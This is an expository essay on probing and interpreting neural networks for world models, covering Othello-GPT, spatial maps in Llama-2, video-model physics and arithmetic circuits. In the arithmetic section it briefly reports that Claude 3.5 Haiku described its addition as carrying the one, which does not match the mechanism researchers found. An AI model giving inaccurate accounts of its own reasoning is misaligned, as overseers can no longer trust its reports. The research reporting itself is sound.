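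To show that networks learn from such features, the researchers altered photographs slightly so that a trained network put each one in a randomly chosen class, and then labelled each photograph with that class. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, such as an obvious dog with the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It classified 63.3 per cent of them correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the ten classes. In a stricter version, they gave all the pictures of one class the label of the next, so that their visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the new network still scored 43.7 per cent. The alterations that made the first network answer "cat" must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

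These patterns also hold in new photographs from the same source, so they are not accidents of one training set. But they may not be properties of cats. The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether they are artefacts of the way a network processes images or real features of the world that people miss. A feature can be real even if people can't see it. Many flowers, for example, have ultraviolet markings that guide bees. An artefact can also be useful if someone understands where it comes from.

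One way to investigate is to test whether a pattern is invariant. If it still predicts cats after a change of camera, file format and type of network, it is probably a property of the animals or of how light reflects from them. If it disappears when someone saves the pictures in another format, it is a property of the files. The answer could well differ between patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues' experiment does not settle the question because their training and test photographs came from the same collection.

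### Planning after a change of colour

Recent systems that predict the results of actions allow a more direct test, because experimenters can change how a simulated world looks without changing how it works. In May 2026, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues did this in *stable-worldmodel* with Push-T, a task in which a small disc has to push a T-shaped block into position. One of the systems, LeWM, turns each image into a compact code, predicts how actions will change the code, and searches for actions that lead to the goal.

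With the colours unchanged, LeWM succeeded 94 per cent of the time when the starting positions and goals came from expert demonstrations like those in its training, and 50.8 per cent of the time when they came from random movements, so colour did not cause that drop. Changing only the colour of the disc then reduced success from 50.8 to 12 per cent, and changing only the colour of the background reduced it from 50.8 to 6 per cent.

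Colour does not affect how a disc pushes a block, so a system whose code recorded only positions and angles would have planned just as well. LeWM's success rate stayed high on white and greenish backgrounds but collapsed on red, blue and purple ones. Maes and colleagues suspect that LeWM relies on particular colour contrasts instead of the task's geometry. It may still have learned something about pushing. The part that predicts movement may have been sound but received unfamiliar codes from the part that encodes images.

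Other results support the idea that much depends on the encoder. DINO-WM, which uses an encoder already trained on a wide variety of images, had a success rate of only 20 per cent on the same random positions, but it still reached 18 per cent with a new disc colour and 10 per cent with a new background. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) found that, in a different task with a cube, DINO-WM and a system that represents objects separately stayed close to their normal success rates under every change. LeWM coped fairly well with new colours and sizes of the cube, but a new background colour or camera angle brought its success rate close to 48 per cent, the rate for random actions in that task.

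An encoder can also learn to ignore irrelevant details. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) trains one to give similar codes to scenes that behave alike, much as an efficient encoding in Dalla Riva's theory merges states that no task distinguishes. When the background of a maze changed, the effect on its planning success ranged from a 10.3 per cent improvement to a 2.6 per cent loss. This kind of encoder may reduce success under normal conditions. In a version of Push-T with little training data, adding one to a DINO system lowered its normal success rate from 0.48 to 0.36, though the system did better on average over five visual changes.

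The size of a visual change is a poor predictor of how much it will harm an agent's performance. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (November 2026) tested agents that navigate simulated houses. Changing the lighting shifted the image's colours by about five grey levels and left one type of agent's success rate at 0.95. Changing the goal's appearance shifted the colours by only about one level but cut that agent's success rate from 0.94 to 0.58. The paper recommends deliberately changing the variables that matter to a task instead of measuring how much the images differ.

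Invariance tests are useful, but a new goal and new lighting are different kinds of change. An agent that has learned to find one object cannot know that a different-looking object is now the goal, however good its model of the house. Its failure would count against its model only if something else about the object, such as its shape or place, still identified it. Before using an invariance test, someone has to decide which changes leave the relevant facts the same. Past data cannot settle that, just as they cannot rule out the hypothesis that emeralds are grue.

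## Reading the state of the world from a network's activations

Experimenters who change a system's surroundings learn about it only from its behaviour. With a neural network they can also look inside, because a computer can record every activation. The recording is a long list of unlabelled numbers, so researchers train a probe to find out whether the activations represent some fact, such as where a city is or what occupies a square of a game board.

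### How to train and score a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model's activations contain the latitudes of places. They run thousands of place names through the model and record one layer's activations for each name, a list of numbers *a*₁, …, *a*<sub>*d*</sub>. A linear probe predicts the latitude from a weighted sum of these numbers:

*ŷ* = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*<sub>*d*</sub>*a*<sub>*d*</sub>.

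Training adjusts *b* and the weights until the squared errors are as small as possible, usually with an added penalty on large weights. It changes nothing in the language model. The researchers then test the probe on new names and compute

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average latitude).

*R*² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the average latitude. If latitudes typically lie 25 degrees from the average, an *R*² of 0.91 means a typical error of 25 × √(1 − 0.91), or 7.5 degrees. For a fact with only a few possible values, such as whether a square is black, white or empty, the probe computes one weighted sum for each value and picks the value with the largest sum. Its score is the percentage it gets right.

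A weighted sum can do little calculation, so if it gives the right answer, the fact must already be in the activations in nearly finished form. The network's next layer also begins by taking weighted sums, so it could use the fact too.

### A network that saw only moves

The best-known probing experiment concerns the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks like.

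In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed each game's moves in order, using one label, such as "E3", for each of the 60 squares where players can move. It included neither the board nor the rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent of the time after.

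To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on test sequences that were not in its training data.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time on the seventh layer, but its error rate stayed above 25 per cent on the random network.

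To see whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations. To change a white disc to black, for example, they used gradient descent to adjust the activations, rather than the probe's weights, until the probe classified that square as black. They repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also receive information about the original board. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal one as an error. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

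In a further 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board. The average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. A table of move sequences cannot handle such a board, which is like a game of tic-tac-toe that starts with two crosses already in place.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes work after all if they classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of by colour. Black discs count as "mine" after odd-numbered moves and as "yours" after even-numbered ones. With these labels, a linear probe reached up to 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for colours.

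Let *m* be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let *t* be +1 after odd moves and −1 after even ones. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = +1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product in all four cases, so a linear probe can't find the colour even if the activations contain both numbers. The first probes were trained to predict black or white, so they missed information that the activations held as "mine" or "yours".

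This also made editing simpler. To turn one of "your" discs into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc in the same way left 0.02. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the finding beyond one small network. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

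### Whether the probe does the work

In the first experiment, the nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself. Mitchell argues in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that Othello-GPT's activations could have been just a compressed copy of the moves. A powerful enough probe, trained on the correct boards, could then have learned how moves change the board. The comparison with a random network only partly answers this objection, because that network may scramble the moves in ways that make them harder to recover. Mitchell was unimpressed until a linear probe succeeded, because a linear probe is too weak to compute the board from the moves.

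Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to label each word as one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They also trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn those labels only by memorising the label for each word. The probe's selectivity is its score on the part-of-speech task minus its score on the control task.

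| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe's 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe does nearly as well on meaningless labels. Even the linear probe memorises a lot. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

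*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes entirely from the probe. The task's random labels depend only on which word is present, so activations that identify words clearly make the task easier. Low selectivity may therefore be partly due to the activations.

A control task also has to account for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will still help with a task when researchers insert it elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes did better than the controls in all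 50 comparisons, on versions of LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as evidence that the activations encode a property. That may be right, but the network's processing may have contributed little to the encoding.

### Information that the input already contains

A network can be trained to predict a swinging pendulum's next angle from its previous ones. The pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed. If a linear probe recovers the speed from the network's activations, that doesn't show the network learned to compute it. The approximate speed, (θ₂ − θ₁)/Δ*t*, is a weighted sum of two successive angles, so a linear probe could also recover it from a layer that simply copied its input.

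A theorem by Floris Takens shows how general this problem is. If *n* numbers describe the state of a system that follows fixed laws, then under mild conditions 2*n* + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the state, up to a smooth change of coordinates. For the pendulum, five angles are enough. The reconstruction may be nonlinear, but a network that receives a long enough series of measurements may already have the whole state in its input.

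The corresponding problem for language is that words that appear near each other tend to have related meanings. Counts of which words occur together already contain rough linear patterns for things like gender and which capital belongs to which country. A probe that finds these patterns in a language model may be finding something that simple counting would also produce.

### A definition with four conditions

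In 2025, three of the six researchers behind the Othello experiment published a definition that takes these objections into account. Li and colleagues describe a network and its surroundings with five functions:

- α turns the world *W* into the network's input *X*.
- *f*₁ turns the input into activations *Z*.
- *f*₂ turns the activations into the output *Y*.
- *g* is the probe, which turns the activations into a simplified state *M*.
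- φ turns the world directly into the same simplified state.

The activations contain a world model if φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) for every state *w* of the world, at least approximately. This means that reading the state from the activations with *g* gives the same result as computing it directly from the world with φ. Both *g* and φ must be simple, because otherwise almost any network would qualify. Four further terms describe what kind of world model it is.

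| Term | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No similarly simple function gets the state from the input | There is no simple *h* with *h*(*x*) = *g*(*f*₁(*x*)) |
| Emergent | No similarly simple function gets the state from the output | There is no simple *h* with *h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = *g*(*z*) |
| Causal | The state determines some aspect *h* of the output that varies | *h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = φ₂(*g*(*z*)) for some function φ₂ |
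| Local | The model needs to work only in some situations | *w* belongs to a part *W*′ of *W* |

Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Radford's group found a single neuron whose activation showed whether a review was positive or negative as well as the best methods of the time did. Here the world consists of the reviewers and their feelings, *M* is the reviewer's feeling, and *g* just reads off one neuron.

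This model seems to be learned, though that depends on what counts as a similarly simple function of the text. No single character shows a reviewer's feeling. A weighted count of words such as "great" and "broken" would show it fairly often, but would miss much that depends on context. The model is emergent because the network outputs a prediction of the next character, which by itself reveals little about the reviewer. If Radford's group had trained the network to label reviews as positive or negative, finding the label inside it would not have been surprising.

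The evidence that the model is causal is that the network generated positive text when researchers fixed the neuron at one value and negative text when they fixed it at another. This intervention was necessary because positive reviews both activate the neuron and lead to positive continuations, so the causal equation could hold on ordinary reviews even if the neuron contributed nothing. A later paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction, but Li and colleagues consider its results unclear. In any case, the model is not causally complete, since a reviewer's feeling doesn't determine the next letter.

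Locality limits the scope of a claim but doesn't add another test for it to pass. The evidence about this neuron concerns reviews, so the claim should probably cover only text of that kind. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

Othello-GPT meets the conditions unusually well. Whether a square is occupied is not learned in the defined sense, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its label appears among the moves. A disc's colour is learned, because it depends on every capture since the disc was placed and no simple function of the moves determines it. The board is probably emergent, since a list of legal moves does not determine the colours of many discs. The edits show that the board is causal, which also meets Harding's requirement that a network use the information it carries. The evidence does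 not show how the network works out the board, which could involve many narrow rules.

### Maps of space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of 39,585 places from the activations of Llama-2 language models given the places' names. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, *R*² was 0.91 for the world and 0.86 for the United States, but only 0.36 for New York City. Probes for the years historical figures died reached 0.84. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

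Gurnee and Tegmark saw that the map might come from such a probe rather than from the model. If the model merely had one feature for each country, the probe could learn from its training examples where each country is. To test this, they left out one country at a time and tried the probe on it. For each place, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. This error is 0.5 for random predictions, and leaving out the country raised it from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes usually put a missing country in the right direction but the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

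Li and colleagues said that more work was needed to show that these maps were learned. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did some of this work by applying the same kind of probe to static word vectors instead of activations. A word's static vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises the words it appears with. Barenholtz represented each place by the average of the vectors for the words in its name.

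These averages gave an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates, compared with 0.87 for the smallest Llama-2 model. Some surprising clues to location are British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", which are closer to the vectors for eastern places, and the names of American universities, which are closer to those for western places. When each place had its own vector, learned from Wikipedia's text and links, *R*² rose to 0.79. This comparison favors the static vectors, because each one is already assigned to the correct place, while Llama-2 has to infer which place a name refers to.

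Barenholtz also shows that a high *R*² proves little about a map. Someone who knew only each place's country, and always guessed the average position of that country's places, would score about 0.96. Llama-2 did encode some finer detail. Its median error was about 760 kilometres, compared with 2,450 for the Wikipedia vectors, and it ordered places within countries better, though still poorly.

A mathematical explanation for the static vectors' success comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Suppose that how often two months appear together, relative to how common each one is, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that the best word vectors then consist of waves. The strongest pair of components for month *k* is proportional to

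(cos(2π*k*/12), sin(2π*k*/12)),

which places the twelve months in order around a circle. Years and places do not wrap around in this way, so they form open curves and curved sheets, from which a linear probe can still recover approximate coordinates. The researchers found similar shapes in large language models. The circle survived even when they removed all the data on months appearing together, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season.

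When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, the probe predicted the locations of places there worse than a constant guess, whichever set of activations or vectors it used. The waves may also help explain this result, because a straight line can closely follow part of a wave and still be far off beyond it. The failure shows that the probe does not extend to new regions, but the model may still have a map.

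Llama-2 learned where places are in the everyday sense, because a name like "Fenway Park" contains almost no geographic information. The static vectors show only that much of this knowledge can be learned by counting neighbouring words. Knowledge learned this way can still be accurate, since people write about nearby places together partly because they are near each other.

There is some evidence that Llama-2 uses its knowledge of space and time. Gurnee and Tegmark found neurons that respond to location or date. Setting one "time neuron" to different values changed the model's predicted decade for a famous song, film and book. Switching off a "space neuron" cut the probability of "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna to about a seventh (a rise in loss of 1.97). These interventions support a causal role for the neurons, but they are less specific than the Othello edits. A closer equivalent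 would be to move one city on the recovered map and check whether the model then gave it different neighbours and a different climate.

Research on emotions has the same strengths and weaknesses. Sofroniew and colleagues reported in 2026 that the emotion a story's character feels can be identified from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, even when the story never names it, and that changing these activations influences the model's behaviour. Barenholtz tested similar stories written by another model and found that averaged word vectors were enough to pick the right emotion from twelve options 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. The interventions suggest that the emotion representations are causal, but word associations alone can provide much of the information about which emotion a character feels.

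### Physics in video models

A video diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a video remains. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, tested whether such models distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. To get real videos into the model, they ran its process backwards in 100 small steps, from the finished video to noise, and recorded the activations along the way. They then trained linear probes on these activations to tell plausible videos from implausible ones.

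Averaged over two collections of videos, the probes were right 81.27 per cent of the time with WAN-1.3B and 71.36 per cent with a version of V-JEPA 2, a network trained to predict missing parts of videos in an internal code. This is surprising because researchers often expect that kind of prediction to produce better physical knowledge than generating images does. However, the figures are averages over all of each network's layers, so they partly measure how widely the information is spread and do not compare the networks' best layers.

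The diffusion models receive videos in compressed form, and linear probes on that input did no better than chance. The plausibility signal is therefore learned by the 2025 definition. It also seems to be emergent, because the models generate videos rather than classify them by plausibility. However, the researchers did not try the same probes on the output.

The evidence is less clear for other physical quantities. Probes also recovered a thrown ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting speed with an *R*² of at least 0.88. But two frames are enough to estimate a speed, as with the pendulum, so these results mean little unless the same probes are also tried on the input. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) compares the two for several video models. When the input is noisy, probes recover more physical information from the activations than from the input. As the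 input gets cleaner, the result varies by quantity, because clean input already contains much more information about some quantities than others.

The causal condition is the hardest for these models to meet. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time while the model generated a video, and used their probes to score how plausible the result was. In WAN-1.3B, noise in the early layers did the most damage, whereas the probes worked best on the 22nd of its 30 layers. The researchers suggest that the model establishes physical structure early, but that this structure becomes easy to read only later. However, noise in an early layer could spoil a video in many ways unrelated to physics, and the researchers measured the damage with the same probes they had used to find the signal. They accept that their results are mainly correlational.

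More specific edits are possible. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) mentions work by Alam, who used a probe's direction to change what a video encoder treats as physically normal. The equivalent of the Othello test for a video-generating model would be to edit the activations until a probe's estimate of a ball's speed doubled, then measure whether the ball in the finished video moved twice as fast.

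## Whether the computation is one procedure or many heuristics

Probes and edits don't show how Othello-GPT works out the board from the moves. It might apply one general procedure to every move or combine hundreds of rules that each cover a few squares. These two methods would produce different mistakes. A child who adds in columns but forgets to carry will get every sum with a carry wrong, while a child who has memorised separate sums will make mistakes on the ones they haven't memorised. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability reconstruct a network's computation, which sometimes lets them predict failures on inputs that nobody has tried.

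### Adding numbers as angles

The clearest reconstruction is of a small network that does clock arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on addition modulo 113, in which numbers return to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The training data included 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking.

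The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. An ordinary clock face, with 12 numbers instead of 113, shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine and adds two angles using the identities

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*,  
sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.

For 8 + 6, the cosine is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the sine is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. No step has to check whether the total has passed 12, because passing 12 means going further round the circle.

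The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between the answer's angle and the total. The right answer scores 1, the maximum. But 113 numbers on one circle are only about 3° apart, so its neighbors on the circle would score 0.998. The network avoids these near-ties by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart, where a step is 1/113 of a turn. If the five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number after it about −2.

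Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing and removing parts of the network. They replaced 433 of its 512 neurons, the numbers that a layer computes, with simple formulas in cosines and sines. The average penalty rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. They then kept only the ten directions in the activations that carry the cosines and sines for the five circles, which halved the already tiny penalty. Removing only those ten directions raised the penalty to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by rating all 113 answers equally likely. If the account were mistaken, the first two changes would probably have removed something the network needed.

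The circles also explain the late jump. At each stage of training, the researchers measured how well the network did with only the five circles and how well it did without them. The network memorised sums for the first 1,400 passes, then built up the circles until about pass 9,400. Its score on unseen sums stayed poor while the circles formed, so the score did not reveal that the network already contained much of a general procedure. The jump came over the next few thousand passes, as the memorised answers disappeared. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large adjustable numbers, and the circles need smaller numbers than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never made the jump.

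Networks that learn this task do not all work in the same way, but *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* found similar trigonometry in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

That 2026 study also observed grokking. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some simpler networks use every available circle instead of a handful, and that changing the training settings can produce different circuits. It proposes that all these networks share a more abstract algorithm.

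### Local rules in Othello-GPT

Nobody has found such a tidy procedure in Othello-GPT. In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues examined what its neurons respond to and concluded that the model probably works out the board by combining many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* gives two examples. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. The other is that if nobody played B4 before A4, then B4 is empty. The first rule is often right, because a move at the edge has to trap discs and is likely to trap them along the row. It can be wrong if the move trapped discs only along a column or diagonal, in which case other rules have to outweigh it.

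The network must also determine which moves are legal. A move is legal if it traps a line of discs, and an 8 × 8 board has 1,036 patterns that allow this, counting every combination of starting square, direction and length. Lin and colleagues found neurons in three of the network's eight layers that together detect about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search by fitting each neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In one later layer, trees at most four questions deep explained over 70 per cent of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but did much worse when they removed the neurons.

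They also switched off the neurons linked to a single pattern, such as a particular diagonal. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8 per cent of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in most positions where the pattern made the move legal, something else kept its probability from falling that far.

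A collection of heuristics should be least reliable in unusual positions, whereas a program that applied the game's rules exactly would handle every position correctly. There is some evidence that the network does worse in unusual positions. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that its top prediction is illegal 0.06 per cent of the time overall but 1.33 per cent of the time after a player has had to pass, which the list of moves does not mark. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58, when a disc's colour may depend on dozens of earlier captures.

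### Rules of thumb for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar collection of rules in four large language models. They gave each model problems such as 226 − 68, replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem, and recorded which replacements changed the answer. The important components formed a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on problems it had answered correctly. About 200 neurons in each of the circuit's later layers did most of the computation.

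In Llama3-8B, the researchers matched 91 per cent of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes the model more likely to output a number in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each rule raises the right answer's score only a little, but several together can single it out. For example, the only number between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 is 158.

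Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and affected other problems less. Missing rules did not seem to cause the model's errors. More rules covered the problems it got wrong than the ones it got right, but together they supported the right answer slightly less strongly.

The 96 per cent figure shows where the model does its arithmetic. The 91 per cent figure depends on categories that the researchers chose by looking at the neurons, and a neuron counted as following a rule if its strongest responses overlapped enough with the problems the rule covers. Neither figure measures how much of the arithmetic the rules explain. The knock-out tests are better evidence that the rules matter. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers saved copies during training, the rules built up gradually from the earliest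 copy the researchers tested. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism, unlike in the modular network.

A rule of thumb can also explain a specific weakness. Someone who writes a sum from left to right has to choose the first digit before working out the carries. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that language models predict the carry by looking only one digit ahead. With two numbers, the next column leaves the carry undecided only if its digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. With four numbers, up to 3 can carry over from further right, so the next column leaves the carry undecided three times in ten. The models did fairly well with two numbers but failed with several.

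### The same neurons under two descriptions

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to a single procedure in some of the models that Nikankin and colleagues examined, including GPT-J. They found that the three language models they studied represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating these points, much as the modular network does.

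Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one rather than the two paths they had found.

The most detailed account is *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not move six places round a circle, although its activations arrange the months in one. A group of 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one layer, does the adding, and the same neurons are used for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

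Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through the example of 6 + 8. On a circle with two positions, 6 and 8 are both at 0, so their sum is at 0. On a circle with five positions, they are at 1 and 3, so their sum is at 4. On a circle with ten positions, their sum is also at 4. The sum must therefore end in 4, and larger circles show roughly how big it is.

To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied activations from ordinary sums into questions about months. The model then gave the month matching the copied sum about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. The researchers could also change the answer by directly changing the positions on the circles, but only when they made the signals ten times stronger than normal, so the circles may not be the whole mechanism.

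The conversion back to months is less reliable than the addition. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the model is always right when the total is 12 or less, but its accuracy over totals up to 96 is 36.3 per cent. Feucht's group looked at questions the model got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. In 63 per cent of their tests, the model had computed the correct total, in this case 30, but failed to convert it to June. A general procedure could do this by subtracting 12 twice.

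A neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 is a heuristic by Nikankin's criteria, because it responds to a simple pattern in the numbers. In Feucht's account, a neuron like this is also part of an adder that works for many pairs of numbers and several kinds of question. Nikankin and colleagues accept that language models use circular representations of numbers but think these are only part of the mechanism.

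Researchers can also mistake one procedure for many heuristics if they analyze it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every available frequency, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, a network can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Once the analysis used these exponents instead of the numbers themselves, the neurons fell into clear groups. Othello-GPT's rules might look simpler in other terms too, though nobody has shown this.

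### When rules add up to a model

Memorised facts can be part of a general procedure. Schoolbook addition combines 100 memorised single-digit sums, such as 6 + 9 = 15, with a method for carrying. It works for numbers of any length because people reuse the same sums in every column. A table of every sum of two numbers below 1,000 would have a million entries and still not cover 1,000 + 1. So how widely a network reuses its rules matters more than whether it has memorised them.

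Othello-GPT is a mixed case by this standard. One sentence defines the complete list of 1,036 patterns for legal moves, but the network uses different neurons for different squares, which suggests that it learned much of the list piece by piece. Mitchell points out that rules learned this way would be hard to adapt to a 10 × 10 board. The list would have to grow to 2,256 patterns, while a program that follows lines of discs in every direction would need only a new board size.

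The network's representation of the board is more unified than the rules that use it. Linear probes use 192 directions, one for each possible state of each square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) showed that one set of vectors for squares and another for colours can generate these directions, and that the square vectors reflect the board's rows and columns. The paper's probe was 99 per cent accurate with 58 per cent as many parameters as the linear probes. Most of that reduction is automatic, because two directions are enough to distinguish three states, so the layout of the square vectors is better evidence of shared structure.

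Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested whether networks reuse board representations across games by training them on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. Probe directions from standard Othello could edit the network's representation of the board in this variant nearly as well as the variant's own directions. The network had apparently learned one way to represent a board and used it for both games, but it had trained on both, so the result doesn't show reuse in an unfamiliar game.

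Mitchell argues for a sharp distinction between heuristics and an abstract model. She compares Othello-GPT's rules to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to circles. A large enough collection of rules can be accurate in familiar cases but hard to use for new questions. She suggests that people form abstract models partly because they can't remember enormous numbers of rules, whereas a large network can store them.

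The case for a continuum between one procedure and many heuristics starts from how computers run ordinary programs. A program that finds legal moves might use a short loop to check every square in every direction. If a chip ran all the checks at once, an engineer looking at its circuits would see hundreds of small, separate tests and no loop. A neural network also runs many computations in parallel, so finding many local rules in it does not rule out a simple overall description.

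Othello-GPT's design also prevents it from tracking the board as a person would. A person updates the board after every move, up to 60 times in a row. The network has only eight layers, and its representation of the board is complete only in the later ones. Because information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, the early layers cannot start from the finished board when the next move arrives. They have to work from the moves and partial results, and applying many rules in parallel may be the best way to do that in so few layers.

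People also mix methods. Someone who remembers that 4 × 25 is 100 may still be able to multiply any two numbers on paper. The evidence from networks fits a continuum from one procedure to many heuristics better than it fits two separate categories. The modular network is near the single-procedure end, Llama combines a reusable adder with an unreliable conversion to months, and Othello-GPT applies many local rules to a shared representation of the board.

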